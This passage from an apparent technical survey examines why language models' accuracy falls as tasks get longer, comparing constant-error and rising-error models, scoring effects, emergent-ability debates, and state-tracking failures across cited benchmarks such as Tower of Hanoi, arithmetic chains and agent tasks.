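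The benchmark by Chapra and colleagues allows a direct test of the constant-rate formula because its difficulty parameter is the number of steps. In one task, the model updates seven variables that must always hold different values. In another, it rotates, shifts and swaps the contents of a three-by-three grid. Chapra and colleagues fitted one error rate for each model and task, using 40 problems at each length. The table compares the formula with the measured accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

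| Steps | Variables: measured | Variables: formula | Grid: measured | Grid: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% |
| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

The formula fits the variables task reasonably well, and accuracy declines gradually, with no sudden drop. Chapra and colleagues write that the fit leaves no systematic pattern in either task, but Claude's accuracy on the grid task falls faster than the formula predicts up to 20 steps and then levels off. Lucky answers may explain the levelling off, since 21% of Claude's correct final grids followed a mistake in the working. None of the five models was a reasoning model, so these rates can't be carried over to models that write a long chain of thought.

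### Partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring gives a solution zero whether it fails on the second move or the second-to-last. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, measured how much of this difference the scoring hides. They gave 15 models up to three hours per task in a command-line terminal. In 30 of the tasks, the model had to write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering tool. The model could see six examples of the tool's behaviour, and the team tested its program on three hidden ones.

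The average score on these 30 tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit for reaching each of six stages. Most of the attempts that failed outright had therefore reached at least one stage. The stages may not be equally hard, so a score of 0.653 does not mean that the models did 65% of the work.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 43% of the benchmark's 77 tasks and had an average partial score of 0.69. The tasks do not come in graded sizes, so these results can't show whether partial credit would make a sudden drop in scores more gradual.

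Suppose a Tower of Hanoi solution is scored by the share of moves completed before the first mistake, and the error rate is again 0.001 per move. The constant-rate formula then gives an estimated average score of 88% at eight disks, 63% at ten and 24% at twelve, compared with 77%, 36% and 1.7% under all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit makes the fall gentler but does not remove it, because each extra disk still roughly doubles the number of moves.

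Looser grading can also make models look better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long chains of calls to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments, so if errors were independent it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it scored 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final segment and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so mistakes elsewhere in the chain don't lower the score.

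### The 2023 argument about sudden abilities

The idea that scoring can create sudden changes comes from an earlier dispute about model size. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly showed. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability of about $p^L$. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 3% to 33%, 59% and 95%.

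Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. With larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. They acknowledge in a footnote that the formula is only an approximation, since its assumption that tokens are independent is false.

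Their curves hold answer length fixed while the model improves, whereas the puzzle curves hold the model fixed while the answer gets longer. In both cases, a small change in one quantity produces a large change in the score because the formula multiplies many probabilities.

The argument does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still jumped once the models' training error fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that finer scores smooth out only some of the jumps.

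## Error rates that rise with length

If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, accuracy falls exponentially as a task gets longer. Researchers can test this by measuring accuracy at many lengths on a task that repeats one simple operation. On most tasks of this kind, accuracy falls faster than exponentially, so a step in a long task is more likely to go wrong than the same kind of step in a short one.

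### Nineteen accuracy curves

In a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised, researchers measured such curves on three tasks. The first is letter replacement, where the model changes the letters of a string according to a given rule. The second is adding two whole numbers. In the third, which comes from quantum mechanics, the model multiplies two "Pauli strings" (rows of the symbols I, X, Y and Z) position by position. Some of the products carry a factor of i or −i, where i is the imaginary unit, and the model has to combine these factors into one. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

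Letter replacement had four versions, the Pauli strings were graded in two ways, and not every model did every task. This gave 19 curves, each based on roughly 3,000 to 25,000 problems. The table shows the length at which accuracy falls to 50%, for one version of letter replacement and the stricter grading of the Pauli strings.

| Model | Letter replacement | Addition | Pauli strings |
|---|---|---|---|
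| GPT-5 | 167 | not run | not run |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

On letters, Grok 4 lasts more than twice as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro before failing, but on addition Gemini 2.5 Pro lasts almost five times as long as Grok 4. As with the puzzles, the threshold depends on both the model and the task.

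The steepness of a curve can be measured without fitting a formula, by dividing the increase in length that brings accuracy from 80% down to 20% by the length at which accuracy is 50%. A steeper curve has a lower ratio, and any constant error rate gives exactly 2. On the 19 measured curves the ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.55, with a typical uncertainty of about 0.04, so all of them are steeper than a constant rate can produce. The team's statistical comparison also rejects the constant-rate law on all 19.

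### A formula with a growing error rate

To describe the curves, the team uses

$$\text{accuracy} = \exp\left(-b\,N\,a^{N-1}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, and $b$ is roughly the chance of a mistake in a one-step task. Each time the task gets one step longer, the error rate of every step is multiplied by $a$. A task of $N$ steps has an average error rate of $b\,a^{N-1}$ per step, and multiplying by $N$ gives the expected number of mistakes. If $a = 1$, the error rate is the same at every length and the formula becomes the constant-rate law.

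If $b = 0.001$ and $a = 1.05$, a single step goes wrong once in a thousand tries, and each added step raises the error rate by 5%.

| Steps | Error rate per step | Accuracy with rising rate | Accuracy with constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 58% | 95% |
| 80 | 4.7% | 2% | 92% |

The growth compounds, and by 80 steps the error rate is 47 times its starting value. The two curves are hard to tell apart at 20 steps, so accuracy on short problems is of little use for predicting the fall on longer ones.

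The exact form of the law is not established. The team also fitted three other steep curves, each with two adjustable numbers. The best fit on 14 of the 19 datasets was a stretched exponential, $\exp(-(N/N_0)^{\gamma})$, in which the error rate grows as a power of the length. The formula above fit best on three datasets and an S-shaped logistic curve on two. All four curves put the 50% point in nearly the same place, between 332 and 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. The length at which accuracy falls is therefore well measured, but predictions far beyond the tested lengths depend on the choice of curve.

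The team also offers a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which random links tie the correctness of each position to that of every other. In this model, accuracy stays high and then drops steeply, but only because the team assumes that the links stay equally strong as the task grows. If the links weaken with length, as physicists normally assume, the steep drop disappears. The model illustrates how interactions between positions could cause abrupt failure, but the team doesn't claim to have found such links inside a language model.

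### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli propose a mechanism involving attention, the operation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their argument has four steps.

1. Imagine a small transformer that performs the task perfectly. On that task, the real model is assumed to behave like a copy whose internal settings are slightly wrong.
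2. Each step of the task depends on only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. The faulty copy also gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, and each one adds a small error. Errors that point in random directions partly cancel, so their sum grows as the square root of the length $c$. Errors that point the same way grow in proportion to $c$. The tokens come from a small set such as the ten digits, so the same errors keep recurring, and Raju and Netrapalli choose the second case.
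3. The model outputs the token closest to its internal result. A small error does no harm, because the right token is still the closest. Once the error crosses a threshold, a wrong token appears.
4. The largest error that arises during an answer has $q$ independent components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to $c$. The answer is correct if this error stays below the threshold.

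With $Z_1, \dots, Z_q$ for standard bell-curve variables, the result can be written as

$$\text{accuracy} = P\left(Z_1^2 + \dots + Z_q^2 < \frac{q}{r\,c^2}\right).$$

$r$ measures the noise per token, and accuracy falls to one half at a length somewhat greater than $1/\sqrt{r}$. $q$ is meant to count the wrong tokens that seriously compete with the right one, and in practice it sets how steeply accuracy falls. The published version uses the incomplete gamma function, which also allows values of $q$ that are not whole numbers. When $c$ is small, the right-hand side is very large and success is almost certain, so accuracy stays nearly flat before it falls. A constant error rate can't produce this flat stretch.

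Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- nested linear transformations, a chain in which each number is the previous one times an entry from one list plus an entry from another
- choosing entries of a list with the largest sum, with no two next to each other
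- Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed procedure
- binary addition
- multiplying 7,869 by ever longer numbers.

The formula followed the measured accuracy closely in most of the 24 combinations of model and task, with visible deviations in a few.

### Shuffled disks and a supplied rule

In the Tower of Hanoi test, the length $c$ is the number of moves requested. The prompt gives a rule for moving ten disks with shuffled labels. To find move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk goes round the pegs in a fixed cycle, so the model doesn't have to plan.

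In the fitted formula, accuracy still falls to 50% at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the Gemini 2.5 Pro fit ($q = 3$) with a constant error rate that gives 50% accuracy at the same number of moves.

| Moves | Fitted formula | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 20% | 34% |
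| 400 | 3% | 12% |

With a constant error rate, adding one disk doubles the number of moves and can lower accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. With $q = 3$, the limit is about 57 points. If only length mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro would solve six disks 98% of the time, seven disks 52% and eight disks 11%. These drops are close to the abrupt falls in the puzzle experiments, and they don't require any failure of planning.

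The fitted numbers don't apply to the ordinary puzzle. For R1, the formula predicts about 0.2% accuracy at 255 moves, but in the test by Shojaee and colleagues, R1 solved the standard eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18% of its attempts. With shuffled labels, the model has to look up a name at every move, whereas the standard solution is familiar from the web. The noise per step therefore depends on how the puzzle is presented as well as on its length.

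### Where the formula fails

On ordinary addition, the formula fits Flash and R1 but does not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, whose errors are erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would invalidate the first step of their argument. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and prescribes every operation: split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add the pairs and carry. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

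That defense is reasonable, but the fitted value is $q = 0.56$, and it's unclear what 0.56 competing tokens would mean. On the nested linear transformations, $q$ is also hard to interpret as a count, since it is about 14 for Flash and about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both models choose from the same digits. In those fits, Flash's accuracy falls very steeply, from 80% to 20% between about 90 and 125 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's makes the same drop between about 100 and a little over 500 steps, which is no steeper than a constant error rate would give. It's safer to treat $q$ as a measure of steepness.

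The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect, since nobody has observed the accumulating errors inside the three models. Assuming that errors partly cancel, so that their sum grows as $\sqrt{c}$, fits the data as well as assuming that they all point the same way. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the second assumption because it gives smaller values of $q$. The good fits support the idea that some process builds up and then crosses a threshold, but they don't show what that process is.

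The formula also has a long tail, because at great lengths its predicted accuracy falls more slowly than any exponential, as $c^{-q}$ according to the appendix (the main text gives $c^{-2q}$). The formula with the growing factor $a$ has no such tail. Accuracy at those lengths is so close to zero that a few hundred samples per length are too few to distinguish the two formulas.

### The same steps inside a longer task

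Accuracy can fall faster than the constant-rate law predicts because later steps are more error-prone than earlier ones, or because every step is more error-prone when the task is long. An accuracy curve can't distinguish these cases because it only shows how often the whole answer was right.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, separated them by scoring each step. The task was the chain of nested linear transformations, with almost the same prompt as Raju and Netrapalli used. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain, with the same numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

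Further runs on new chains gave gaps of about 10 to 14 percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had a gap of 31 points when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. With the decoding settings that Qwen's developers recommend, the longer task barely affected accuracy on the early steps. The extra errors were concentrated in steps 19 to 24, where the chance of a mistake was 1.8% if the task ended there and 13.4% if it continued.

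Later steps were also more prone to error. If the second half of the 48-step chain had been no harder than the first, then for each chain, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the share that got the first 24 right. Qwen's share was at least 50 percentage points below that square.

Most of Qwen's loss of accuracy on the early steps came from the longer input. When the lists in the prompt held 48 entries instead of 24 but the model still had to compute only 24 values, its accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by only another 1.3 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy. These results are consistent with the idea that irrelevant tokens disturb the model, since it did not need the extra entries to compute the 24 values.

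Prompt length doesn't easily explain the Tower of Hanoi results. The prompt for eight disks is barely longer than the prompt for five, while the model's own output grows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks but makes early mistakes on eight, so the cause must lie in the model's own working or its choice of method.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests whether errors in a model's own earlier text make it less accurate later. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. In every turn it sees one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Almost every model tested gets the first turn right, but when Qwen3-32B answers without a chain of thought, its chance of making no mistakes falls below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also drops as the conversation goes on.

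To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters rewrote the models' earlier answers. When they corrected every earlier answer, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, were then almost perfect. When the experimenters inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

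*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in written reasoning. A step had a 3.1% chance of an error in tracking the problem's state if the previous step was right, and an 8.9% chance if the previous step was wrong.

Such clusters of errors can't explain a performance cliff, because under all-or-nothing scoring the first mistake is enough to fail the answer. They can even make perfect answers more common. If two steps each go wrong 10% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when the mistakes are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together. A cliff depends on the error rate when every earlier step is correct, and on whether that rate rises with length.

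### The case for slower decay

*Beyond Exponential Decay* argues for the opposite conclusion, that accuracy falls more slowly than a constant error rate predicts. Its formula with separate rates for key and ordinary tokens is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of key ones, whose correctness depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. The argument is that ordinary tokens become easier to predict as the text grows, so that $e_{\text{non}}$ shrinks towards zero and only $k$ matters.

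Accuracy then depends on how fast $k$ grows with $n$. Suppose key tokens have a 1% error rate and other tokens have none. If $k$ grows as the square root of $n$, accuracy is 73% at 1,000 tokens and 37% at 10,000. If $k$ stops growing at 50, accuracy stays at about 61% however much longer the text gets.

The paper's main measurement is an earlier finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A fixed share means that $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, so accuracy still decays exponentially, though at a lower rate, from 40% at 1,000 tokens to about 0.01% at 10,000. The measurement therefore doesn't support either kind of growth. The slower growth is a hypothesis, based partly on systems that compress long texts with little loss. According to the limitations section, the predicted curves are arguments from other studies, and nobody has yet fitted them on a single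 benchmark.

The argument also concerns natural text, where getting an ordinary word wrong often does no harm. In letter replacement or a list of Hanoi moves, nearly every token of the answer must be right, so the number of key tokens grows with the answer's length, and a slower fall in accuracy is unlikely.

### A large study of agents

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 agent tasks covering software, web research and document processing. In these tasks, the model works through many rounds of reading files, running commands or searching the web. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. With the simpler of two agent set-ups, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer tasks.

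Khanal and colleagues conclude that, for most models, success falls faster with task length than it would at a constant error rate. They treat a medium task as about twice as long as a short one and a long task as about four times as long. At a constant error rate, a model that solves short tasks with probability $p$ should solve medium ones with probability $p^2$ and long ones with probability $p^4$. In their two examples, Qwen3 30B should have solved 33% of long tasks but solved 22%, and Mistral Nemo should have solved 29% of medium tasks but solved 12%.

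The same check on all ten models gives weaker support. Six fall below the prediction on medium tasks, one of them by less than a point, but only two do on long tasks. Mistral Nemo is above the prediction on long tasks, with 12% against a predicted 8%. The multipliers are also rough, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent. Partial scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but barely changed on document tasks.

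The evidence for a levelling off at the longest tasks is no stronger. The rise from 50.5% to 52.1% is small compared with the uncertainty in most individual scores, often 7 to 10 points either way, and it comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B's jump from 37% to 55%. The simplest explanation is that the tasks that take people longest were not much longer for the models.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay to clustered errors, but clustering makes flawless runs more likely, as the two-step example shows. A more informative finding is that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Longer tasks were therefore harder from the start, which matches what Zhao found for chains of calculations. However, the long tasks in Khanal's study are different tasks from the short ones, and their opening steps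 may simply be more difficult.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether errors can be repaired. An agent that breaks a program can see a failed test and fix the program, but a wrong move in a finished list of Tower of Hanoi moves stays wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of fixing an error, about 60% survive.

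Grading has a similar effect. *APIFlow-Bench* checks only some of the intermediate results. For chains of two segments, the success rate predicted by assuming independent errors matches the measured rate almost exactly, at about 84%. At 20 segments, the predicted rate is 41% and the measured rate is 74%.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes decay look slow. Suppose half the tasks have a constant error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half a constant 2%. Average accuracy is 52% at 100 steps, 42% at 200 and 34% at 400. If all tasks had the same constant error rate and accuracy was 52% at 100 steps, it would be 27% at 200 and 7% at 400. The model fails almost all the hard tasks by 200 steps, so beyond that the average depends mostly on the easy ones. An average over many kinds of task can therefore flatten even when the error rate per step for each kind is constant or rising.

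Zhao proves a general version of this for the success curves that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, fits to tasks of different lengths. A gentle curve can occur whether the error rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. The repetitive tasks avoid much of this ambiguity because every problem in a set uses the same operation and differs mainly in length. They therefore provide stronger evidence for a rising error rate than the agent study provides for or against one.

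Running each task several times can help when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail, whereas if all are equally hard, two runs will agree only as often as expected by chance. Zhao shows how to estimate the error rate within a task from this agreement, but the method assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which is false for the chains of calculations.

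## Losing track of the problem's state

Poor state tracking is one possible reason that error rates rise with length. State tracking means keeping a correct record of the problem's current situation, or state, as the solution unfolds.

### A wrong move and a wrong record

In Tower of Hanoi, a list of the disks on each peg fully describes the state, for example "left 4, middle 3, right 2 1". Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the rules fix the order within a stack, so N disks have $3^N$ possible positions, or 6,561 for eight disks. The model chooses each move from a position that it has either written down or reconstructed from its earlier moves, by finding the last move of each disk.

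This allows two kinds of mistake. A model can have the position right and still choose a bad move, or it can have the position wrong and choose a move that would be good if its record were correct. The second could happen if a model made the first eight moves of the four-disk puzzle correctly, leaving disk 4 on the right peg and the others on the middle peg, but then recorded disk 3 as already on the right.

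| Move | True position (left / middle / right) | Recorded position (left / middle / right) |
|---|---|---|
| After move 8 | empty / 3 2 1 / 4 | empty / 2 1 / 4 3 |
| 9. Disk 1, middle to left | 1 / 3 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 3 |
| 10. Disk 2, middle to right | 1 / 3 / 4 2 | 1 / empty / 4 3 2 |
| 11. Disk 1, left to right | empty / 3 / 4 2 1 | empty / empty / 4 3 2 1 |

All three moves are legal in the true position, and each is the best move in the position the model has recorded. The model stops after 11 moves because its record shows a finished puzzle, but disk 3 is still on the middle peg. A checker that only tests whether each move is legal would miss the error.

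A model can therefore make an illegal move well after its record of the problem's state became wrong. Shojaee and colleagues found the first wrong move at around move 100 of the ten-disk puzzle, but the models may have lost track earlier.

### A sharp fall as the state grows

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the size of the state while keeping the length of the task fixed. They compare the failure to a phase transition such as boiling, where a small rise in temperature causes a sudden change, but they use the term only to describe their measurements.

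Song and Cai built three simulated environments. In one, the model moves objects between rooms and containers. In another, it navigates rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In the third, it calls software tools that need the results of earlier calls. At each step, one call to the model picks an action from a structured record of the world, and a second call updates that record from the simulator's response. A third call evaluates the action but can't change anything. The simulator tracks the true state, so they could compare it with the record at every step.

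The main grid varied state size, the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40), and state dependency, the number of conditions that an action depends on (1, 2, 4 or 6). Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. On the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success fell as dependency rose. On the navigation task, size and dependency both affected success, and on the tool task, higher dependency lowered success even at size 5.

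A finer scan with one condition per action gave these collapse thresholds:

| Model | State size at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o mini reached it later than GPT-4o, the larger model. None of these is a reasoning model except Haiku, which can run with or without a long chain of thought.

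The study shows where Haiku fails more precisely than how abruptly. Haiku drops from 100% to zero somewhere between sizes 5 and 20. The test for a cliff requires a drop of more than 30 points between neighbouring settings, but each size is double the last, so a steady loss of just over three points per added item between sizes 10 and 20 would pass.

The choice of environment also made steep falls more likely. Song and Cai chose the object-moving puzzle as their main test because it was the only environment to pass a pilot that required both models to drop at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency.

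### Can accumulating errors cause such a fall?

Accumulating errors can make success fall at any steepness if the error rate rises with problem size. Song and Cai are therefore wrong, as a general rule, to argue that accumulation would produce only a gradual decline and that a sharp fall suggests a limit on how much state the model can maintain.

Their data do rule out the simplest way mistakes could accumulate. Suppose every tracked item has the same small chance of going wrong at every step, and one mistake ruins the run. Going from size 5 to size 20 then raises the success rate to the fourth power. Haiku succeeded in all 100 runs at size 5, which implies a true rate of at least 97%, so at least about 89% of runs should succeed at size 20. If mistakes came from pairs of items, and so grew with the square of the size, at least about 62% should still succeed. Haiku failed all 100 runs at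 size 20, which implies a true success rate of at most 3%.

Both results fit only if the expected number of mistakes per run rises more than a hundredfold while the state grows fourfold. Either a capacity limit or an error rate that climbs steeply with the size of the state could cause that, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

The 40-step limit is another possible cause, since larger worlds may need more steps. Song and Cai do not report how many steps each size needs. GPT-4o mini still succeeded at sizes where Haiku failed, so the limit probably doesn't explain Haiku's threshold, but it could explain some of the zeros at size 40.

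### The record usually fails first

Song and Cai examined failed runs near the threshold to find out whether the model's record of the state or its actions failed first. They counted the record as failed when its average accuracy over a short window of steps dropped below one half, and the actions as failed when the model first attempted something the true state did not allow.

Across the three environments, with Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the record failed before the action in 71–78% of runs, in the same step in 22–26%, and after it in at most 3%. In all six combinations of model and environment, the record failed a median of two steps before the action. The record's accuracy fell from 79–88% three steps before the first invalid action to 37–46% at that action.

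These percentages cover only runs in which both failures occurred. They exclude plain wrong moves, where the record was good but the action was invalid, so the true share of wrong moves may be higher. The agent's design also matters, because its planning call works from the record and a bad record leads almost automatically to bad actions, whereas a reasoning model working through a puzzle in one long text can still look back at its earlier steps.

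In a follow-up study of agents' logs, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, found that agents often keep taking valid actions after their overall picture of the task is wrong. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, the rate of valid actions exceeded the accuracy of the state implied by the log by as much as 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was widest when models drew intermediate conclusions. In customer-service tasks, errors came in larger bursts than independent mistakes at the same average rate would produce.

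Other results weaken the comparison with boiling. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents soon abandoned wrong beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Song and Cai conclude that no single sharp threshold applies to all of these tasks.

### Attention that spreads as the text grows

To continue a solution, a transformer has to use attention to find the current state in its own earlier text. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows, so the model reads the state less reliably.

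The main task is to turn one list into another by swapping neighbouring elements, and the difficulty parameter is the smallest number of swaps needed. In one failed attempt, the model had to turn 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 2 3 4 5:

| Swap | List the model wrote | True list |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd elements | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 |
| 2nd and 3rd elements | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 |
| 3rd and 4th elements | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 |

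The model carried out the last swap correctly on the list it had written, but that list no longer matched the actual one. It had recorded the second swap incorrectly, and the swap was also a poor choice because it put 4 ahead of 3. In a sample of 2,847 failed attempts on this and seven other tasks, misplaced elements of this kind were the most common failure, at 35%.

A damaged record would explain why mistakes in these attempts often follow other mistakes, but so would a mix of easy and hard problems. Each step of a hard problem is more likely to fail, so mistakes cluster there even if none causes the next.

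The evidence that attention spreads out comes from five open-weight models, none of them a reasoning model. The measure was attention entropy, which is zero bits when all the attention goes to one token and three bits when it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step. At the lower rate, 30 steps add about 0.7 bits, which is like spreading attention over 1.6 times as many tokens. Higher entropy went with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.68 and −0.74), more strongly in the later layers.

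The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish a cause. Entropy and errors both rise as a solution gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the rise in entropy is also automatic, because a longer text has more tokens to attend to. They calculate that the measured rise accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires. They attribute the rest to declining attention on the tokens that hold the state, which they did not measure separately.

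Accuracy on the list task also falls gradually. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of problems that needed up to 10 swaps, 64.5% at 11–20, 43% at 21–30, 26% at 31–40, 14% at 41–50 and 7% beyond that. The twelve models tested, which included o3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell to 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 swaps. If spreading attention is the cause, it produces a gradual decline, and something else would have to make that decline abrupt.

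### What the capacity bound assumes

The same study derives an upper limit on how much information about the state one attention layer can read in one step. A layer has several attention heads, each of which reads from the earlier text separately. If $S$ is the number of states that the layer can tell apart, the bound is

$$\log_2 S \le c\,H\,\log_2(L)\,\sqrt{d_h},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $L$ the length of the text in tokens, $d_h$ the size of the vector that each head reads, and $c$ a constant. It depends on four assumptions:

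- A head can pick out any one of the $L$ tokens, which takes $\log_2 L$ bits to specify.
- The vectors that a head reads from different tokens are nearly unrelated. The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.08.
- Of the $d_h$ directions in a vector, a head can reliably tell apart only about $\sqrt{d_h}$. The researchers adopt this for convenience and do not derive it. Their check on four open-weight models can't test it, because $d_h$ is 128 in all four.
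- Different heads carry separate information, so their capacities add up.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so the worked example uses GPT-3's 96 heads and $d_h = 128$. For a 128,000-token text and $c = 1$, the limit is about 18,400 bits. Specifying the order of a 16-element list takes about 44 bits, and specifying the positions of eight Hanoi disks takes about 13.

The bound is therefore far too loose to explain any of the failures, and the researchers say that total capacity is not what limits the models. They focus instead on how well the model can read the state at each step, but they have no proof connecting the bound to the error rate. The bound also covers only a single attention layer. A whole network may exceed it because it has many layers and other pathways that carry information forward without rereading it.

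A separate test checked whether the context window, the most text a model can take in, sets the limit. Cutting Llama 3.3 70B's window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed the point where accuracy fell to 50%. This is unsurprising because its answers averaged about 1,400 tokens and would usually fit in either window.

### What separates failing steps from similar steps that succeed

Li, Wang and colleagues (*ARBOR*, 2026) looked for the point in a chain of thought where the reasoning stops matching the true state of the solution. They tested Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. A second model sorted each written step into one of seven operations, such as deriving a result or checking one. An ordinary program then replayed these operations to track the true state.

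The program can use that state to flag each step that the model's earlier results do not allow. In one 24 Game attempt with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model wrote 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its next check caught the unused 4 but not the repeated 8.

Steps like this matter for the final answer. On the planning problems, 79% of wrong answers depended on at least one impermissible step, compared with 13% of correct answers. On the 24 Game, the figures were 65% and 1%. Depending on the task, the model caught between 5% and 31% of these steps the first time it went back to check them, and it left at least 40% of them unchecked.

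Li and colleagues then matched each failing step with up to five steps of the same kind, at a similar point in the text, where the same mistake was possible but did not happen. They trained a classifier to use the state and the preceding steps to tell the two groups apart. On new 24 Game problems, it ranked a failing step above a matched successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the types of the preceding steps, it did so 71% of the time. The full classifier scored 76% on the planning problems. On the logic grids it scored 64%, no better than with the step types alone, so adding the state does not help on every kind of problem.

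The warning signs differed between tasks. Before its mistake in the 24 Game, the model had often stopped restating which numbers were left. In the logic grids, the mistake tended to be the first step after the model started a new case, such as "suppose Carol is in house 6". In the planning problems, the mistake tended to follow a long run of valid steps.

About three quarters of the impermissible steps broke a constraint that the model itself had set within the previous ten steps. This does not fit well with the idea that models lose the state because it lies far back in a long text. In one planning problem about rearranging coloured blocks, the model stacked the red block on the orange one and wrote that red was now on top of orange. A few steps later, it picked up the orange block, describing it as on the table. The written record was correct and recent, but the model did not use it. DeepSeek-R1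 made a similar mistake in the graph problems when it overlooked edges in its prompt.

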